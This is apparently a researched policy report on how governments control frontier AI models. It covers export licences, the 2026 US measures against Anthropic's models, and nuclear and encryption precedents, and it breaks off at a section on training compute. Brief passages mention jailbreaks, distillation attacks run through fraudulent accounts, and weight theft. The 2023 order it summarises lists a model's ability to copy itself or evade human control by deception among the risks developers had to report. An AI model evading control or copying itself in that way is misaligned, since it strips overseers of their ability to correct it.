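# State Control of Frontier AI Models: The Case for Treating Them as Strategic Capabilities, and What Supervising the Labs Would Involve

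## What controlling a frontier AI model means

State control of frontier AI is the use of government authority over how companies build, secure, release and supply the most capable AI models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at a given time. Private companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models. Think tanks debated for years whether governments should control them as they control weapons and defence technology. The question became practical in 2026, when the models grew good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to worry security agencies, and the US government applied its existing powers to products already on sale. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, a supply chain risk. In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign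 person use two of its most capable models, and the company switched them off for everyone. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, reports that the public regained access to one of them after 18 days.

### Five things a state can try to control

A state that wants to control a frontier AI model has to choose among the weights, access to the model, its outputs, the computing power and the people involved, because there is no single object to guard. These differ greatly from one another.

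The weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, are a file that a thief can copy while leaving the original in place. RAND (2024), the US research organisation, estimated that the weights of frontier models run to terabytes, which makes a transfer slightly easier to notice. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the numbers fit into, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. Running a model costs almost nothing compared with training it. For an older generation of models, RAND gave figures of a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (fragments of words), so the training money would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The lab and any cloud company whose machines serve the model hold the weights, and outsiders can mostly only guess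 how well they guard them. RAND proposed a scale of five security levels, from a lab that can keep out amateurs to one that can withstand a state's top-priority operation. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier labs were somewhere between the second and third levels.

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. RAND notes that once weights are published, securing particular copies no longer has any value.

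Most customers of the big American labs have hosted access. The model stays on the provider's servers, and the customer sends text through an app or a programming interface and gets text back. The customer never receives a copy of the weights, and the provider can log requests, refuse them or close the account, so hosted access is by far the easiest of the five to cut off. Its weak point is the safeguards that make the model refuse certain requests. A jailbreak gets the model to give an answer those safeguards are meant to block, but it doesn't give the user the weights, so the provider can still fix the gap or ban the user, whereas it has no such control over someone who has stolen the weights.

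Outputs are harder to control, because customers keep the replies they receive, and enough replies can teach another model. Distillation is the training of one model on another's answers to copy some of its abilities. Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, called it "not inherently nefarious". Google makes its cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling its own larger ones, and academics distil commercial models for research. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model in violation of its terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, and when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within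 24 hours. These are one company's figures about its rivals, in a post that also argues for export controls. The National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued their own warning in September about "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation, as Kelley (2026) reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. Closing accounts cannot fully prevent distillation, because foreign developers also buy logs of legitimate customers' conversations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). A distilled copy has only some of the original's abilities, and Anthropic says it is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

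Computing power is the exception among the five because it depends on physical chips, which nobody can simply copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why it suits regulation. Others can detect the training of a frontier model, because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a conspicuous amount of electricity. Sellers can withhold chips, officials can count them and measure what they do, and very few companies can design or make them. Possession is also uneven, with the United States holding 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%, according to a United Nations count of July 2026 cited in Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine*. But developers can rent the use of chips remotely. Chinese developers did this through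 data centres abroad, and the Commerce Department wrote an interim rule against it only on 16 November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Sastry and colleagues also note that better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a given ability requires, and that some dangerous specialised models never needed many.

The remaining thing to control is what people know. Know-how spreads when an engineer changes jobs, talks, or works for someone else on the side, and no inventory lists it. It matters a great deal. Sastry and colleagues point out that the researchers who developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had about as much data and computing power as their predecessors. Many employees need to know a model's architecture to do their work, and RAND observes that it is small enough for an engineer to memorize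 and take with them. In *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology. In NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before he resigned in September, says he is "90% sure" of the headline's claim, which remains unproven. Controls on know-how also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the June order covered foreign persons employed by Anthropic itself.

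A rule that covers only one of the five leaves the other four open. Even perfect security for the weights would not prevent distillation, and a ban on foreign customers would not stop an engineer from emigrating.

### Degrees of control

A government can also press lightly or hard. From the lightest demand to the heaviest:

1. Reporting. The developer does as it likes but has to tell the state about it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, as Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, summarises it.
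2. Testing before release. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), in the Federal Register, which President Trump signed on 2 June, invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a "covered frontier model" before other trusted partners get it. A covered model is one that the NSA judges to exceed a classified threshold of cyber capability, and a trusted partner is an organisation chosen to receive a powerful model before, or instead of, the public.
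3. Limits on who may use a model. Anthropic and OpenAI used to pick the first users of their strongest models themselves. In July the administration began to dictate the choice, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC, whose report appears as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that it does not approve private companies' releases.
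4. Export licences. The seller needs permission before a good or technology goes to certain countries or persons. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China, and began to judge each application separately, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
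5. Licences to train or release. Here the developer needs permission even to begin, or to sell at home. No US statute requires this, so the example has to be a proposal: in June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an open letter asking for regulation that could block the unsafe release of powerful models, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).
6. Security rules for staff and sites. Defence contractors face background checks and restrictions on hiring foreign nationals. Coxon wants similar rules for AI labs.
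7. State ownership. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 the US government owned all the fissionable material in the country, and private firms could not.

The list is ordered by formal severity, but a formally milder control can be just as restrictive in practice. An export licence is formally milder than a licence to release, yet in June a condition on foreigners' access ended domestic access too, because the company concluded that it could comply only by cutting off everyone. The second item on the list can also become the fifth in practice. Section 3 of the June executive order states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the resulting arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, meaning a nominally voluntary review that developers cannot in practice refuse. Part of the arrangement was never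 voluntary, even formally. The NSA assesses models whether or not the developer takes part, as Breaking Defense (2026) noted, and may not tell the developer what it found.

### Whose powers

The US government has no general statute on frontier models. It relies on three older kinds of authority, each held by a different federal body.

The Commerce Department has authority over exports. Its Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. The bureau normally publishes rules that apply to everyone, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public notice. The regulations also apply within the United States. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in California is a "deemed export"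 to that person's home country. These rules developed around things that cross a border or change hands. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the law is unsettled on whether a provider has exported anything when a foreigner sends a prompt to a model on an American server and gets a reply.

Security authority is more scattered. Under the June executive order, the director of the NSA makes the main decision, which is which models count as covered. The NSA is the electronic intelligence agency inside the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). The Treasury leads a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and CISA, part of Homeland Security, looks after civilian government networks. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order could have given the decision about covered models to a civilian standards agency, and says the process will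 probably run as a classified intelligence function with no public rulemaking. The Commerce Department has such an agency, a centre that tests frontier models. It was founded as the US AI Safety Institute, later became CAISI, and since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) expects the new Congress to ask how the renaming has affected the centre's mission and independence.

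Procurement authority is the power the government has as a very large customer. The Department of War can write conditions into its contracts. It can also issue a supply chain risk designation, a finding that bars a supplier's products from some or all defence or federal contracts on security grounds. Formally, this isn't regulation, because a company can turn down the business. In practice, other contractors may also have to drop a designated supplier, so the designation can affect much more than the department's own purchases.

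So export law deals with who receives a model, the security review with what the model can do, and procurement with the terms on which the state may use it. A lab can satisfy one set of officials and still fail to satisfy another.

### What "treat it like a weapon" leaves open

Tahlia Peterson, a research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Mint that AI "is an unparalleled weapon". Many people in Washington would agree with her but disagree about what follows from that, because states treat weapons and what goes into them in several ways.

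Somebody who wants models treated like weapons might mean a register of chips, an export licence, clearances for engineers or a government laboratory, because states control different strategic technologies in different ways. States count and guard uranium. The nearest equivalent in AI is the chip, and Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to the comparison. Private firms make lasers, sensors and avionics and sell them freely at home, but need a licence to export them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) groups covered frontier models with these dual-use technologies and mentions the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which a group of states coordinate their export controls. A contractor builds fighter aircraft for the state, with vetted staff on secured sites, and has no civilian customers for them. None of these precedents fits well, because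 a model that can find a hole in a bank's software also does routine office work, and a model can be copied and stolen far more easily than an aircraft.

The label therefore decides very little, and each control has to answer for itself on four counts.

Whether control reduces danger depends on what a determined adversary could still get from an open-weight or distilled model, and on who evades the control. The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary review has gaps if a major developer declines to join, the criteria are too narrow or the time allowed is too short. The answer also depends on who is being protected, because measures that protect a ruling party from its own citizens also count as control. Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, wrote in September that advances in machine learning threaten "our political security".

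The drawbacks of state control include lost customers, foreign researchers shut out of their own work, and defenders left without a tool for finding flaws in their systems. Less obviously, if agencies gather sensitive details of every leading model in federal systems, those systems become a target, as the Congressional Research Service points out.

The legal limits on control also depend on whether a statute gives the agency the power it is using and whether the company can contest the decision. By its own terms, the June executive order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer who thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot use the order as the basis for a lawsuit.

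The last issue is who checks the controller. The NSA's threshold is secret, and the administration had still not published its review framework as of mid-October, according to Conner. Rasser argues that the current mix of emergency export controls and closed-door pressure can be influenced by politics and personalities, whatever the merits of a particular decision. He would replace it with a review agency created by statute, with legal powers designed for the job and safeguards against capture by the companies it reviews.

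## How states controlled nuclear knowledge and encryption, 1946 to 2000

People who argue about controlling AI usually cite one of two American precedents. In 1946 Congress made atomic energy a state monopoly, and much of the resulting legal structure is still in force. The State Department treated encryption software as a munition until 1996, but by 2000 the government had largely stopped requiring licenses for published code. These precedents support opposite conclusions about controlling AI, so it matters whether a frontier model is more like atomic energy or encryption.

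### Atomic energy as a state monopoly

Nuclear secrecy began with physicists, before any official asked for it. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, started urging colleagues to withhold their results on uranium fission because he and other European émigrés feared that Nazi Germany would use them. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, the attempt failed that year, partly because of poor communication with the French group. When the scientists took the matter to the government's uranium committee in 1940, an admiral attending the meeting told them to impose whatever censorship they felt necessary. One of the papers they then withheld showed that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain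 in sufficient quantity. Quist thinks the German programme might have looked quite different if its scientists had seen the American result. However, a Soviet specialist noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus American journals were printing and concluded that the subject had become secret.

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, was the first in the United States to put many employees of private companies and universities under secrecy rules. Congress carried those rules into peacetime with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which also transferred the programme from the Army to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

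The Act gave the Commission control of the material, the plants and the knowledge. The Commission owned all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, whoever had made it, and compensated previous owners. It could lend the material to researchers and hospitals in amounts too small for a bomb. Private owners could keep uranium ore, but once it was mined they needed a licence to transfer it. The Commission was also sole owner of every plant that could produce a bomb's worth of material within a reasonable time, and it took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories. It could run the plants itself or hire contractors, who had to report on their work, submit to frequent inspection, follow its security rules and get permission before subcontracting anything. This arrangement comes up again in proposals for AI.

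The 1946 Act made nuclear information secret by default, whereas ordinary classification requires an official to decide that a document should be secret. It defined "restricted data" as including "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing fissile material and on using it for power. Information left the category only if the Commission decided that it was safe to publish. A physicist working alone, with no government money and no access to secrets, could therefore produce restricted data by having an idea, which is why lawyers call such information "born secret". Passing it on with intent to injure the United States could bring the death penalty. Anyone who needed access had to undergo an FBI investigation of their "character, associations, and loyalty". Inventions useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons could no longer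 be patented. Quist calls the Act and its 1954 successor the only US statutes to have set up a programme for restricting the spread of information.

Congress acknowledged in the opening section of the Act that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society, and that the law would need revision. The Commission could license a civilian use only after it had sent Congress a report on that use through the president and Congress had then been in session for ninety days. The Act barred exchanges with other countries about industrial uses until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards, though *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed limited sharing of some restricted data with allies.

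U.S. Congress (1954) made the larger revision eight years later, replacing the 1946 statute with one that let private companies build and operate reactors. The new law provided for construction permits, licences that the Commission could modify or revoke, and a right to hearings and judicial review. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* kept federal ownership of what it now called special nuclear material but allowed its distribution within the country. Congress dropped the ownership requirement only in 1964, according to notes in the U.S. Code. The government gave up its monopoly of the industry in stages, but it kept the restricted data category and the power to license and inspect.

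### The magazine case and the patent office

In 1979 a small magazine, *The Progressive*, tested the rule on knowledge by planning to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. On 9 March, at the government's request, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin temporarily barred publication in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). Later that month Judge Robert Warren replaced the order with a preliminary injunction. Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* quotes his reasoning that wrongly ruling against the magazine would infringe cherished rights, while wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

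The defendants went back to him and argued that the article's three key concepts were already in the public domain, so the injunction kept them from no one. His reply was classified, and the defendants never got to read it. By then, physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory had written to Senator John Glenn, listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, set the matter out in a letter to another senator, which one newspaper printed and several more threatened to print. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* recounts that the government then gave up, the appeals court vacated the injunction, and the article came out in November. No higher court ever decided whether Congress may make information secret from the moment it is created.

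The *Progressive* case was a defeat for control of nuclear information, though it is often described as a defeat for nuclear control as a whole. The injunction bound only the magazine and its writer, while anyone else with a good library could do what Morland had done. But readers of the article still had no plutonium, and the controls on material and plants remained intact because they didn't depend on the secret.

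The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep inventions secret through the patent system. *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires the Commissioner of Patents to order secrecy and withhold a patent if the government has a property interest in the invention and the head of the interested agency thinks publication might harm national security. PolicyRisk's summary of the section explains that if the invention is wholly private, the commissioner first shows the application to the defence agencies, including the Secretary of Defense and, in the statute's wording, the Atomic Energy Commission. An order normally lasts a year, and the agencies can have it renewed. An order issued during a declared national emergency lasts until six months after the emergency ends, unless the agencies agree to lift it sooner. An inventor who discloses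 the invention despite an order can lose the patent and face a penalty, but the law also gives inventors a right to compensation.

This mechanism gives the state some control over purely private ideas, but only those in patent applications. It doesn't cover a training method that an AI lab keeps as a trade secret, because the lab never applies for a patent on it.

### Encryption as a munition

Cryptography was mostly confined to governments and armies until the 1970s. Then university mathematicians began to study it and businesses began to need it for ordinary communication, but the export rules did not change. The United States Munitions List still covered all cryptographic systems and software, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in 1997, and exporting any of it required a State Department licence. The government worried that if good encryption spread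 abroad, foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers could hide their messages from American intelligence.

Daniel Bernstein ran into these rules as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages, and wanted to discuss it with other researchers, so he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department said he needed one for the program, a set of instructions in English and his academic paper, though it later dropped its claim to the paper. Snuffle was partly a joke about the regulations, which controlled encryption but not "one-way hash functions", a common tool that scrambles data irreversibly. Bernstein had shown that almost any such function could serve as the core of an encryption system.

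He sued in February 1995. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel held that source code, the human-readable form of a program, is speech under the First Amendment. In December she ruled that the State Department's licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning that it required people to get official permission before speaking. A few weeks earlier, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996) had transferred non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department and its Export Administration Regulations. The White House (1996) cited the growing use of encryption to protect private data and the importance of the encryption market to the American economy.

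The government gave up less control in the transfer than it appeared to. Export law normally required officials to consider whether foreigners could get the same product elsewhere, but Clinton exempted encryption from that requirement. He gave the Justice Department, along with State, Defense, Energy and the arms control agency, a role in reviewing licences. He also ordered that encryption software be controlled for its "functional capacity" rather than for any value it might have as information. A companion memorandum provided for returning encryption to the Munitions List if a new export statute did not allow adequate controls. The Commerce rule, in the Federal Register (1996), linked the transfer to a plan for a worldwide key-management system. The administration was promoting "key recovery", which lets someone other than the user obtain the decryption key.

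Under the new rules, posting code on the internet counted as an export unless the author blocked foreigners from accessing it, but the same code could be exported freely in a printed book. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, asked for a ruling on his own textbook. He learned that he could export a printed chapter containing encryption code, but would need a licence to export the electronic version if it contained controlled software.

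### What the courts actually decided

Bernstein added the Commerce Department to his lawsuit, and in August 1997 Judge Patel struck down its rules too, though her injunction never took effect because she stayed it while the government appealed. On 6 May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed with her by two to one. The majority in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) reasoned that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, to state an idea precisely enough for others to check. The government argued that code is different because it makes a machine do something, but the judges did not accept that a practical function removes expression's legal protection. They also found the licensing process fundamentally flawed because officials could refuse whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy interests, applications referred to the president had no time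 limit, and no court could review the result. In a footnote they left open whether the same protection extends to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

The Ninth Circuit panel's opinion in *Bernstein*, still cited as the case that made code speech, has no force as precedent. In June 1999 the Department of Justice announced that it was asking for a rehearing (*United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision*, 1999). On 30 September the Ninth Circuit granted one before a larger bench and withdrew the panel's opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The larger bench never heard the case. The Commerce Department relaxed its rules in January 2000, and in April the court sent the case back to Judge Patel (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing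 in October 2002 the government's lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of them. In July 2003 Judge Patel ruled that Bernstein lacked standing because nobody was threatening him, so she never decided whether the new rules were constitutional. In *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), Bernstein said he would be back if the government started harassing researchers.

The ruling that stands is *Junger v. Daley*, which the Sixth Circuit decided on 4 April 2000. The three judges held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that national security can outweigh that protection if the government shows that the harms are real and that its rule would reduce them. They then sent the case back to be reconsidered under the January rules. In these two cases, appeals courts have therefore settled only that source code gets some protection, not how much.

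The speech argument is harder to make for model weights than it was for Snuffle. Weights are billions of numbers that no researcher reads to learn an idea, so they are closer to the object code that the Ninth Circuit did not rule on. Hosted access raises another question, which came up in June 2026.

### Why the encryption controls gave way

The January 2000 rule let people export publicly available encryption source code without a licence, but the Sixth Circuit observed that encryption items still generally needed one for every country except Canada. According to a statement on Bernstein's case carried by the Politech mailing list in 2002, cryptographers also had to send their software to the NSA before showing it to foreigners, and to wait for approval if the source code wasn't public.

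Litigation clearly played some part in the retreat. The government twice changed the regulations shortly before a court was due to rule on them. LinuxSecurity's *Impact of Bernstein Cryptography Case Dismissal on Software Rights* reports a complaint that officials habitually promised not to enforce such laws so that judges would dismiss the challenges. The timing fits but doesn't prove the motive, and the government had other reasons to retreat. By 1996 it was citing the size of the civilian market. The president had to suspend the usual test of foreign availability, which he would hardly have needed to do if nothing comparable had been available abroad. The controls also covered a few pages of text that anyone could legally post abroad on paper. Once people everywhere could get strong encryption, licensing mainly burdened American sellers and professors.

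### Which precedent fits frontier models

Nuclear knowledge and encryption differed in four ways that largely determined how well states controlled them: whether there was a physical chokepoint, how easily they could be copied, how much of their use was civilian, and who had the expertise.

| | Atomic energy, 1946 | Encryption, 1990s | Frontier models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical chokepoint | Fissile material and the plants that make it | None; an ordinary computer is enough | Specialised chips and large data centres, mainly for training |
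| Ease of copying | Designs copy, material doesn't | A few printed pages | Weights copy perfectly; customers of hosted models never receive them |
| Civilian use | Almost none yet | Large and growing | Already on general sale |
| Expertise | Government programme and its contractors | Universities and companies, alongside the NSA | Mostly private labs |

The best case for the nuclear comparison starts with the top row. One graduate student wrote Snuffle, whereas training a frontier model requires scarce chips in large data centres, which officials could inspect much as the Commission inspected its plants. The history of 1940 also supports the comparison, because it shows that withholding one good result can matter when a rival is working on the same problem. Finally, Congress acted in 1946, before a civilian industry existed, and loosened the rules as it learned more, which is easier than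 trying to recall a product that everyone already has.

The comparison between AI chips and fissile material weakens once a model has been trained. When newspapers printed the secret of the hydrogen bomb, their readers still needed fissile material to build one, so controls on that material remained effective. A model's weights are what the chips were used to produce, so someone who steals them has, in effect, stolen the enriched uranium along with the design. Controlling the hardware therefore can't make up for a failure of secrecy in AI as it did for the bomb.

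Most of the rest of the table supports the comparison with encryption. Customers were buying frontier models for office work, programming and research before the government tried to restrict them. The people who know how to build the models work for private companies, which makes the Commission's 1946 solution harder to repeat, because the state was then largely taking over a programme it had paid for and already owned. Foreign developers publish capable open-weight models, which raises almost the same question of foreign availability as encryption did. The legal instrument is also the same, the Export Administration Regulations, with their broad definition of an export. On this view, controls on models should be expected to end as the encryption controls did, burdening American firms while foreigners use something else.

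That prediction is persuasive for weights that a developer has already published, but much less so for a model that stays on its owner's servers. Customers needed a copy of encryption software to use it, but they can use a hosted model without one, and its owner can cut them off. The closest match for a hosted model may be the power reactor of the 1954 Act, where a private company runs a dangerous installation under a licence that the state can revoke, and the public buys electricity without access to the fuel. The comparison is imperfect because a patient customer can distil part of a model from its answers, whereas nobody can rebuild a reactor from the electricity it sells.

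## Compute reporting and the first export control on model weights, 2023 to May 2025

The first federal rules for frontier models, set out in President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) in the Federal Register, required developers to tell the government what they were training and how they protected it, but not to get a licence. In January 2025 his Commerce Department went further and put the weights of the strongest closed models on the export control list. Whether a model was covered by either measure depended on the amount of computing used to train it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and the Commerce Department dropped the export rule two days before companies would have had to comply with it.

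### A reporting duty under the Defense Production Act

Biden had no AI statute to use, so he based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, describes as a Cold War law giving the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. The Act is best known for letting the government have its orders filled ahead of other customers' orders, a power that mattered later in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Biden used only the part that lets the president demand information from companies, including reports and records.

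The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to. These companies had to keep the government informed about:

- training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and the physical and digital security around them;
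- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

Until the government wrote its testing guidance, companies had to report whatever they had found about a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power.

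A developer could have reported alarming test results and released the model anyway. But the reports would have given officials a list they otherwise lacked of who was training which models and who held the weights.

Biden's order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that had at least tens of billions of parameters (individual weights), worked across many subjects, and performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping amateurs make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, or evading human control by deception. A model that met this definition was still covered if its developer added safeguards. The order also covered planned training, and nobody can test a model for these abilities before it exists. Biden therefore told the Commerce Department to work out technical conditions and keep them up to date, and he set numerical thresholds to use until it did.

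The main threshold for models was 10^26 operations, or elementary calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, it was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. A cluster was covered if its machines sat in one data centre, had fast enough connections between them, and could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations a second. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster at that threshold would take 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations.

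In a separate part of the order, Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreigner who used their machines to train a large model that could help with malicious hacking. This part relied on emergency economic powers rather than the Defense Production Act. Until the department defined which models counted, the 10^26 figure applied here too.

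Commerce proposed a permanent version of the domestic reporting rule in September 2024 but never finalized it. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service. The revocation left the Defense Production Act unchanged, so a later president could impose the same reporting duty again.

### Control number 4E091

A week before Trump took office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a much more ambitious measure, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), exporters would need a licence to send advanced AI chips or certain unpublished model weights anywhere in the world.

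The bureau gives every controlled item a code, and it created a new one, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Biden's order had used the same threshold to determine which developers had to file a report. Under the new rule, a developer whose model met the threshold might have to ask permission before putting it on a server abroad.

Open-weight models were exempt whatever their size. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) attributes this to the practical impossibility of containing weights once they are public. That reasoning is sound for weights already on the internet, but it led to the odd result that a company might need a licence to send one copy of its weights to a data centre in Brazil, yet needed none to release the same weights to the entire world. The bureau was protecting the secrecy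 of closed models, which is worth doing if theft is the worry, but its rule did not restrict developers who chose to publish.

The control also did not cover ordinary hosted access, because customers use the model without receiving its weights. It affected developers that wanted to run their models closer to foreign customers, which usually means copying the weights to a data centre abroad.

How easily a company could do that depended on the country. The rule sorted the world into three tiers:

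- **Close allies and partners.** Companies based there could get chips, and closed weights, under a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. The nationality of the owner counted as well as the address. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, chips could not go under this exception to a firm in an allied country if its headquarters or ultimate parent was somewhere else.
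- **Most other countries.** Exports of chips to these countries faced national caps, with an exception for small orders and a special authorisation for approved data centres.
- **Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and Macau.** These were the countries the whole scheme was meant to keep out.

Data centres with the special authorisation had to accept security conditions in return. The baseline security obligations would take effect only on 15 January 2026, eight months after the compliance date for most of the rule (JD Supra, 2025). The conditions were intended to make access depend partly on how well an operator guards what it holds, which RAND's five security levels are also meant to grade.

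The bureau tried to close an obvious gap as well. A foreign company could rent American chips and train a new model on them abroad, so that no weights ever left the United States. The rule therefore extended American jurisdiction to some weights produced outside the country. According to the GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), exporters would also have had to treat certain training of controlled models as a warning sign, and check whether the resulting weights could legally go where the customer wanted them. (The GAO is the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog.)

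### The rescission that took eighteen months

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. It said in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule and called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". In another statement, quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the bureau called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one.

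These reasons concern paperwork and the treatment of friendly countries, which were mostly complaints about the chip rules, and none is specifically about model weights. The department never argued that closed weights could safely be exported to any country. It dropped the control on them along with the rest of the rule, and on the same day it warned companies against using Huawei's AI chips and against letting American chips be used to train Chinese models.

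Some accounts give an earlier date for the rescission, which the GAO's findings partly explain. The department issued a PDF dated 12 May, in which it said it had "initiated" a rescission, and a web page dated 13 May, in which it said it had "announced" one. The difference in wording mattered more than the difference in dates, because the department had only issued a press release and had not legally rescinded anything.

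Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the GAO in November 2025 to examine the effect of that press release. The department replied that it had only begun the rescission process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. In May 2026 the GAO accepted that the planned rescission was not yet final, but concluded that the instruction not to enforce was itself a rule, which the department should have sent to Congress before it took effect. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking transactions against the original rule despite the government's public promise not to enforce it, because the statute of limitations for violations was five years.

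A replacement was slow to arrive. In March 2026 the department withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for exports of AI chips anywhere in the world. Eastland's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* (2026) reports that a week earlier the department had promised not to return to the Biden framework, which it now called "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous". The formal rescission took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It removed the country tiers, the 4E091 control and the data-centre authorisation, among other things, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The bureau kept its worldwide claim over certain foreign-made chips and put its new controls on data centres that serve Chinese companies, shifting the emphasis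 from weights back to hardware.

The delay matters for June 2026, when the department restricted two of Anthropic's models by letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Commerce was unlikely to have classified the models under a control number, since the bureau had rescinded the rule that would have created one. By the GAO's account, the number was still in the regulations, and Reddie, writing that month, described it as a requirement the bureau was not enforcing. Either way, the department had spent a year disavowing the only export control ever written for model weights, and it used a letter instead.

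### What 10^26 measures

Regulators like training compute because they can work it out with a pencil. The usual estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

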